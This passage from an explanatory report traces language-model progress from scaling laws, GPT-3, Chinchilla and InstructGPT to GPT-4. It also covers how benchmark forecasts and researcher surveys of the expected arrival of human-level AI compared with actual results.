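Since *C*₀ is constant, loss is proportional to *C* to the power of minus 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. With one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the true next piece. With ten petaflop-days, the loss is 2.37 and the typical probability is about 9%. With 100, the loss is 2.11. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

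These returns were small but steady over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The trend showed no sign of weakening at the top of that range, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 2.1 can do that one with a loss of 2.4 cannot.

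Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times as much text, because larger models needed less text to reach a given loss. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this advice seems odd at first because Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters.

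### GPT-3 and the news-article test

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), followed this approach. The largest language models had already grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in roughly two years, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that use the parameter, and the other four are for calculating how to adjust it. Training GPT-3 therefore took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

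Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's ability to do tasks it wasn't trained for would grow with size as smoothly as loss had fallen. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and let the model continue the pattern without changing its parameters. When they told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model used the word in a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other". On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. GPT-2 had rarely managed this kind of learning from examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

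To test the writing itself, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news website. Models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each wrote an article of about 200 words for every headline. Software chose the articles so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged which were real. The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers from the scores, so guessing would score 50%.

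| Source of the generated articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 62% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers trying to tell articles by the full GPT-3 from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did somewhat better than chance with articles by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was about the size of GPT-2. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for the full GPT-3 was again 52%, compared with 88% for a deliberately bad model.

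The hardest article for readers to identify as machine-written was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgements on it were correct. The easiest was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his dinner jacket. In it a television presenter tells him "You can change your mind" three times in a row, yet only 61% of judgements were correct. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and made up the details. The test therefore showed that readers could no longer recognise short machine-written articles by their style, but it did not measure whether the articles were true.

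Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 still sometimes repeated or contradicted itself and became incoherent over long enough passages. It also had difficulty with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from increasing its size and the amount of training data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* also described "surprising behavior", but noted that specially trained systems still beat GPT-3 on some well-known benchmarks.

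### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

Over the next two years, developers kept enlarging their models but barely increased the amount of training text. One model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this wasted compute. It compared more than 400 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, developers should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

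Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. A training run usually starts with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones, on a schedule planned in advance. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their runs the same schedule and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would have achieved. The model had not yet had its small final adjustments at that point, so its loss was higher than it would have been in a run scheduled to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best balance between size and text shifts slightly as models get larger.

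One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows why balance matters:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having limited parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. If a developer keeps increasing *N* but not *D*, the second term shrinks towards zero while the third stays the same. By these estimates, GPT-3 should have been trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times the number used.

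DeepMind tested the idea by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 other varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

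This was strong evidence, although it came from only one pair of large models. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent in the formula, which is implausibly narrow for a fit to about 400 runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputed their confidence intervals. But the two other estimation methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used also supported roughly equal growth.

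Chinchilla performed better than forecasters would have predicted from either its number of parameters or its training compute. Its parameter count would have placed it well below GPT-3, and its compute would have placed it level with Gopher.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Another improvement required no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the worked examples in the prompt. Such examples ordinarily give a question and its answer, but theirs also gave the reasoning in between, which they called a chain of thought.

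*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces the best-known example of a prompt with a worked solution. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans, with three balls in each. In the solution, he starts with five balls, the two cans add six, and the total is eleven. When a new problem follows in the prompt, the model writes out similar steps before it answers.

Writing out the steps of a problem helps a model because it does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it answers immediately, it has to fit all the arithmetic into that calculation. If it writes out the steps first, each one becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can split a long problem into several short ones.

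Wei and colleagues put eight such examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM then achieved the best score so far on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The previous best system was a version of GPT-3 trained on the task, with a second program to check its answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that researchers soon found a way to make a model write out its reasoning without examples, by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step." Later in 2022, Google's Minerva used written-out reasoning to set a new record on MATH.

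The gains from better prompting were largest in very large models, which had the ability before anyone knew how to prompt for it. A score from 2021 therefore measured both the model and the prompting methods of the time, and it could rise later without any change to the model.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text and did not necessarily follow instructions. A request for a short story might produce a list of similar requests, since lists of writing exercises are common on the web. Users learned to write prompts whose natural continuation was the text they wanted.

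Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, removed much of the need for such tricks through post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
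2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings, for about 33,000 prompts, to train a separate reward model that predicts which response a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model responded to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

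Contractors preferred the responses of OpenAI's InstructGPT 85% of the time over those of GPT-3 when both models had 175 billion parameters. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The contractors even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing, where the response should use only information from the supplied document, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT still invented facts on occasion, hedged at length when answering simple questions, and accepted false premises.

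These ratings have a weakness, because the raters belonged to the same team whose preferences had shaped the responses. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often. But both groups were small and worked for OpenAI.

Benchmark scores in early 2022 would not have revealed this improvement, which did more than any other change to make these models usable by ordinary people. The training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, although the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary text prediction. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only a small share asked for classification or short answers, which are easy to mark automatically.

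In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, for which it had applied similar training to a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series, and offered it free in a chat window. This was the first experience most of the public had of a capable language model, but the main methods behind it had been published in March.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Most of its evidence of GPT-4's ability comes from exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top tenth of candidates, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom tenth. On the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at about the 99th.

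GPT-4's other results were much weaker. It ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on a similar site. On the exams that depend most on writing, it did no better than GPT-3.5. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school entry test, which is about average for people who take it. Both also scored 2 out of 5 on each of two advanced high-school English exams. By these measures, GPT-4 got things right more often than GPT-3.5 but didn't write better essays.

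OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from users and showed raters one response to each from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, without saying which was which. The raters preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

Some of the exam questions had appeared in the training text, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also compared GPT-4 before and after training it to follow instructions, and the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. This fits the evidence from InstructGPT that a model's knowledge comes from predicting text and that the later training mostly makes it easier to use.

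### MMLU scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

MMLU gives the clearest comparison over the whole period. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the GRE and the US medical licensing exam, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a sample question about what bromine is like at standard temperature and pressure. The correct answer is a red-brown volatile liquid, and the wrong ones include a colourless gas and a yellow metallic solid.

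| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ (estimate) | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | not published | not published | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | not published | 86.4% |

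The first three scores come from Hoffmann and colleagues and the last two from OpenAI. In each case, the model received five sample questions with answers before each real question. People without special knowledge averaged 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts in each subject would average 89.8%. GPT-4 came within 4 points of that estimate. The best earlier result OpenAI listed was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with additional training.

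Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the MMLU score rose by almost 24 points, although training compute less than doubled. By Kaplan's formula, that much extra compute would lower the loss by only about 3%. Better data, better training and a better balance between size and data presumably account for much of the gain, but the score also rose far more than anyone could have guessed from the loss formula. Later models score close to the maximum on MMLU and most of the other tests described here, so these scores are now only of historical interest.

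### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

GPT-4 also gave OpenAI a chance to use scaling laws for a real forecast. Its researchers trained a series of much smaller models by the same methods, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is again training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Since loss falls as compute rises, *b* is negative. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, which Kaplan's formula had left out. The researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. They tested it on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training text, and the final loss landed very close to the fitted curve.

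OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 was impressive across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, but outsiders can't fully check it. OpenAI published the prediction only after it knew the outcome, and its chart shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's without giving the actual amount.

The researchers then tried to predict something closer to a practical skill, how often GPT-4 would write a working program for problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group they extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The prediction they published as an example, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but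 GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The method works only if smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally. Otherwise, their measured success rate is zero, and the researchers have no curve to extend. The forecast therefore left out the hardest problems and any ability that small models lacked completely.

Even forecasts based on a measured trend could be wrong. A task called Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a sensible decision given the odds, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

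## Forecasts of test scores made in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from its own smaller models, but outsiders who forecast test scores in 2021 and 2022 had only published results and their own judgement, and they mostly guessed too low. The worst miss was on MATH, where paid forecasters in 2021 predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but a model reached 50.3%. Some forecasts made a year later on the same benchmarks were much more accurate. Errors were less one-sided in forecasts of things other than test scores. For example, forecasters tended to overestimate the growth of computing power.

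### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran his 2021 contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. His research group had released MATH earlier that year, when the best model scored 6.9%. Between August and the end of September, 60 to 70 people entered forecast distributions for the contest's four benchmarks. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, an average of about $20 per person for each question.

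Besides MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt chose two vision tests. Something Something v2 measures whether a program can recognise what is happening in short videos. The other measures how often a program still recognises the objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after someone has altered the images slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
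| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% | 10 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the other two were inside. Scores on MATH and MMLU tend to rise together, so missing both is weaker evidence of bad calibration than two unrelated misses would be. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

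These forecasts looked bold in 2021. The forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, but he assumed the forecasters were right. The best model came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022. By 2025, leading models could solve about 97% of a 500-problem selection from MATH.

Steinhardt suspects that most researchers in the field would have guessed even lower than he did, though hardly any had recorded a forecast that could confirm this. At least one had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what models could do.

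### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google announced Minerva, the model that set the record on MATH, on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's deadline (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022). Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high.

The 2022 result depended heavily on the lucky timing of the announcement, but a later announcement would only have postponed the miss, because the forecast for June 2023 was just 21%. The published record was also out of date, since an existing OpenAI model scored about 20% when Minerva's developers tested it. Two days after the announcement, one of the developers, Wu (2022), wrote in an online forum that their result "was predicted to happen in 2025".

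The developers started with PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues had used to test chain-of-thought prompting. They trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematical notation. The usual software for cleaning web text removes many of the symbols, which can make an equation meaningless, so the developers kept them. They put several worked solutions in the prompt to make the model write out its steps. They had it attempt each MATH problem 64 times and took the most common answer, a method called majority voting.

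Voting helps because correct attempts all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to differ. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but over 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 19 times and the most common wrong one about 6 times, so the vote will almost certainly be correct.

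Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) uses Minerva's paper to work out how much each change contributed. Voting added almost 17 points on MATH, so the model would have scored about 33% or 34% with a single attempt per problem. Size mattered less, since the full model scored only 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion parameters, about a ninth as many. The rest of the rise from 6.9% came from the mathematical training, the written-out steps, and a better starting model than earlier researchers had used.

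Scores on the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU show the effect of voting separately from the other changes. PaLM scored 58.7%. Minerva scored 63.9% with one attempt at each question and 75.0% with voting.

Minerva sometimes reached the right MATH answer through faulty reasoning, but Dyer and Gur-Ari estimate that this happened in less than 8% of cases for the 62-billion-parameter version. About half of Minerva's mistakes were calculation errors, such as cancelling a square root incorrectly. For comparison, the computer science students who had tried MATH for its creators scored between 40% and 90%.

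"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned in 2021 that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need new methods if this continued. Planned Obsolescence takes this to mean the researchers expected a long wait. But the warning was correct, since a model nearly nine times larger gained only 7 points. People misjudged how soon better methods would arrive and how little some of them would require. Neither voting nor writing out the steps required new training.

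### Excuses for the first miss

The forecasters had little money at stake, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions. They may also have been unsuited to the task, since such forecasters mostly practise on geopolitics. Steinhardt took these explanations seriously but still concluded that the progress had been surprising.

The website's limit on the width of forecasts probably mattered for MMLU. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about it in his notes on that question and later estimated a 40% chance that a free choice of distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he hadn't used the full width available, and he thought the result would very likely have landed above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

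Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They used a tool that accepted any distribution, so neither low pay nor the website can explain their answer. They saw roughly a one in four chance that the best MATH score would reach 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached it in 2022. They gave no probability for 2022, but it would presumably have been much lower.

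A better defence is that Wei and colleagues had not yet published chain-of-thought prompting when the contest closed, so nobody could have been expected to name the methods Minerva would use. Still, a forecaster can allow for a discovery without knowing what it will be. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, and scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a program predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A reader of Steinhardt's results gave this example and argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

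A central forecast of about 13% was reasonable on the evidence available in 2021, but the forecasters were wrong to treat any score above 20% as almost impossible.

### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing possible improvements, estimating how much each might add and comparing the total with past trends.

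For MATH, the trend was hard to use because nearly all the progress had come in one jump. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and extending that trend gave 85% for June 2023. Steinhardt guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave 71%, and his list of possible improvements suggested the same figure. He raised his median to 73%, partly because the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, was 74%. For MMLU, his median was 82%, and the Metaculus forecast was similar.

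The result on MATH was 69.6%, about 3 points below his median and at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The result on MMLU was 86.4%, about 4 points above his median and at the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. Two results are too few to tell which is the better forecaster, especially as he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards that of Metaculus.

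Hypermind's forecasters did worse. In mid-July their medians were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The result fell within their final range for MATH but was again far above it for MMLU.

The MMLU forecast was too low even for what existing models could do between them. Chinchilla held the record, with about 67.5% overall, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57. Using Minerva's answers for them would therefore have added

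(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and brought the total to 74.2%, more than the Hypermind median for a year later. Steinhardt had published this calculation and called their forecast too low. They had another four weeks to change it before the question closed. One participant suspected that Hypermind's traders were less informed than other forecasters, and that the website pulled their guesses down by showing them the current score.

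### Which improvements Steinhardt foresaw

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether his MATH forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. The new record came from OpenAI researchers who had adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. The table compares what he expected each improvement to add with his estimate a year later of what it had added.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 (points) | Estimated in 2023 (points) |
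|---|---|---|
| Better choice among several attempts | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More training text in general | not considered | 2 |

The later estimates are also guesses, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data. They add up to 18 points, while the actual rise, from 50.3% to 69.6%, was 19.3 points.

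Steinhardt had expected the largest gain to come from a better way of choosing among attempts. The OpenAI researchers had a method that added about 10 points, but it didn't count toward the official score because they had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded. Training on mathematical text seems to have helped slightly less than it did for Minerva, because they used only 1.5 billion tokens of it, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Steinhardt had not considered that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respect.

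The largest contribution came from training meant only to make the model put each step of a solution on its own line. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. Similar training had raised GSM8K scores from 74% to 82% in earlier work, so Steinhardt thinks this training also improved the model's reasoning.

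The total was close to his forecast partly because these errors cancelled out. He had expected a median gain of 21 points, only slightly more than the actual rise, if a large organisation tried to improve the MATH score. A forecast that depended mainly on better voting would have failed. By considering many possible improvements, he made a fairly accurate forecast without knowing which ones would work.

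His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had expected the gains to come mainly from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its own tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another where they disagreed, and then made their final forecasts. The organisers mainly wanted to learn about threats to humanity, but they also asked for forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024.

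The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were very low. In the opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time. Steinhardt thinks they did not foresee Minerva and may not have had time to account for it. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

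By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI test results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems first performed at gold-medal level in the olympiad in July 2025.

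| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, and the specialists came closer each time. If the olympiad question had been whether an AI system would reach gold level by July 2025, the superforecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, where lower is better. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25.

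Specialists may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technical progress in general. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Higher expectations made specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which is consistent with the two groups' nearly equal accuracy over all 38 questions.

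Median forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Extending the current trend had also been more accurate than individual forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the medians were better than this method. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change.

Extending the trend would have worked badly on MATH, however. Published scores had barely risen before Minerva, so the forecast would have been far too low. Immediately after Minerva, the same method would have forecast 85% for June 2023, about 15 points too high. Forecasters needed some idea of why the score had jumped, and Steinhardt had one from his list.

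Discussion with other forecasters didn't always help. Planned Obsolescence reports that specialists and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The specialists had started much higher and came down after talking to the superforecasters, who moved up only slightly. The post predicted a $1 billion run by 2025.

When Steinhardt reviewed the first Hypermind results in mid-2022, he thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than general forecasters did. In the tournament, however, the AI specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the general forecasters'. He suggests that researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than their colleagues, and that researchers think harder about a written forecast than about a casual guess.

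### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The contests described so far included only a few questions about AI. A larger set comes from a Metaculus tournament that the research funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

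For each question, Prieto calculated the result's percentile in the combined Metaculus forecast, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If a forecaster has no bias, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The results of all 69 questions were close enough to an even spread that a statistical test found no sign of bias.

But errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could easily be chance.

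Prieto considers the interpretation that AI improved quickly at tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind, but is wary of it because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Several questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of those machines lack the graphics processors that developers use to train language models. The number of papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines. The largest misses on computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics processors, which Prieto attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

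The underestimates on benchmarks are harder to dismiss, although Metaculus forecasters had no long-standing habit of underestimating AI progress. In July 2021, Prieto analyzed 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Prieto also examined 34 questions from a series that began in late 2019 and found no bias in either direction.

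The forecasts in the tournament were not very accurate overall. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic score, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero, which is the score for a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that both comparisons were misleading. Many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site and makes forecasting harder. He also pointed out that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three. The perfect forecast gives high probabilities to middling sums such as 7 and low ones to 2 or 12, so it does worse than the even spread whenever an extreme sum comes up. A good forecaster can therefore beat an even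 spread only 70% of the time.

When Mühlbacher asked how seriously to take the pattern on benchmarks, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated progress up to then. He did not assume this would continue, because he thought forecasters had probably raised their expectations in response, as he had.

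## How expected dates for human-level AI moved from 2012 to 2026

AI researchers moved their expected dates for human-level AI much earlier in the years when test scores were beating forecasts. In 2016, their combined answers to a survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. By December 2024 that date had moved to 2042, with almost all of the change coming after the summer of 2022. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the revisions show how forecasters reacted to progress and whether they really kept predicting that human-level AI was twenty years away.

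### Surveys of researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much less demanding definition than the one AI Impacts used later. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The sample was small, with 170 replies, and two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general-purpose AI. People at such conferences may well expect HLMI sooner than their colleagues do.

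AI Impacts reduced that problem by sending its survey to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they worked on. It has run the survey four times.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
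| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2022 date also appears as 2059, which Grace (2022) gave in her first summary of the results.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 invited people replied, and that AI Impacts then removed the replies of people it had invited by mistake.

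A response rate of 10% or 15% would matter most if people with strong views about human-level AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by offering each participant $50, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Most groups replied at similar rates, but researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

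The survey probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which AI Impacts draws its names. This gap is harder to correct for, but if those researchers share the optimism of the people who run their companies, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date than 2042.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is too large to attribute to who answered. AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The form of the question doesn't explain the change either. In 2023, even the estimate from the version that produced later dates was 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

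### Testing the twenty-year saying

If researchers always thought human-level AI was the same distance away, the expected date would move one year later every year, and the 2016 estimate of 2061 would have become 2069 by 2024. Instead, the 2024 estimate was 2042, which is 27 years earlier than 2069. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the two estimates, and the other 19 come from researchers moving the expected date from 2061 to 2042.

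From 2016 to 2022, researchers barely changed the date by which they expected human-level AI. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, they moved it 13 years earlier.

Much of the research behind the new systems was already public when the 2022 survey opened on 12 June, so forecasts based on published results would have shifted sooner. GPT-3 was two years old, Chinchilla and chain-of-thought prompting had been out for months, and Google announced Minerva while the survey was running. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between that survey and the next, which suggests that many researchers changed their minds after using a capable chatbot, or seeing others use one, rather than after reading the papers.

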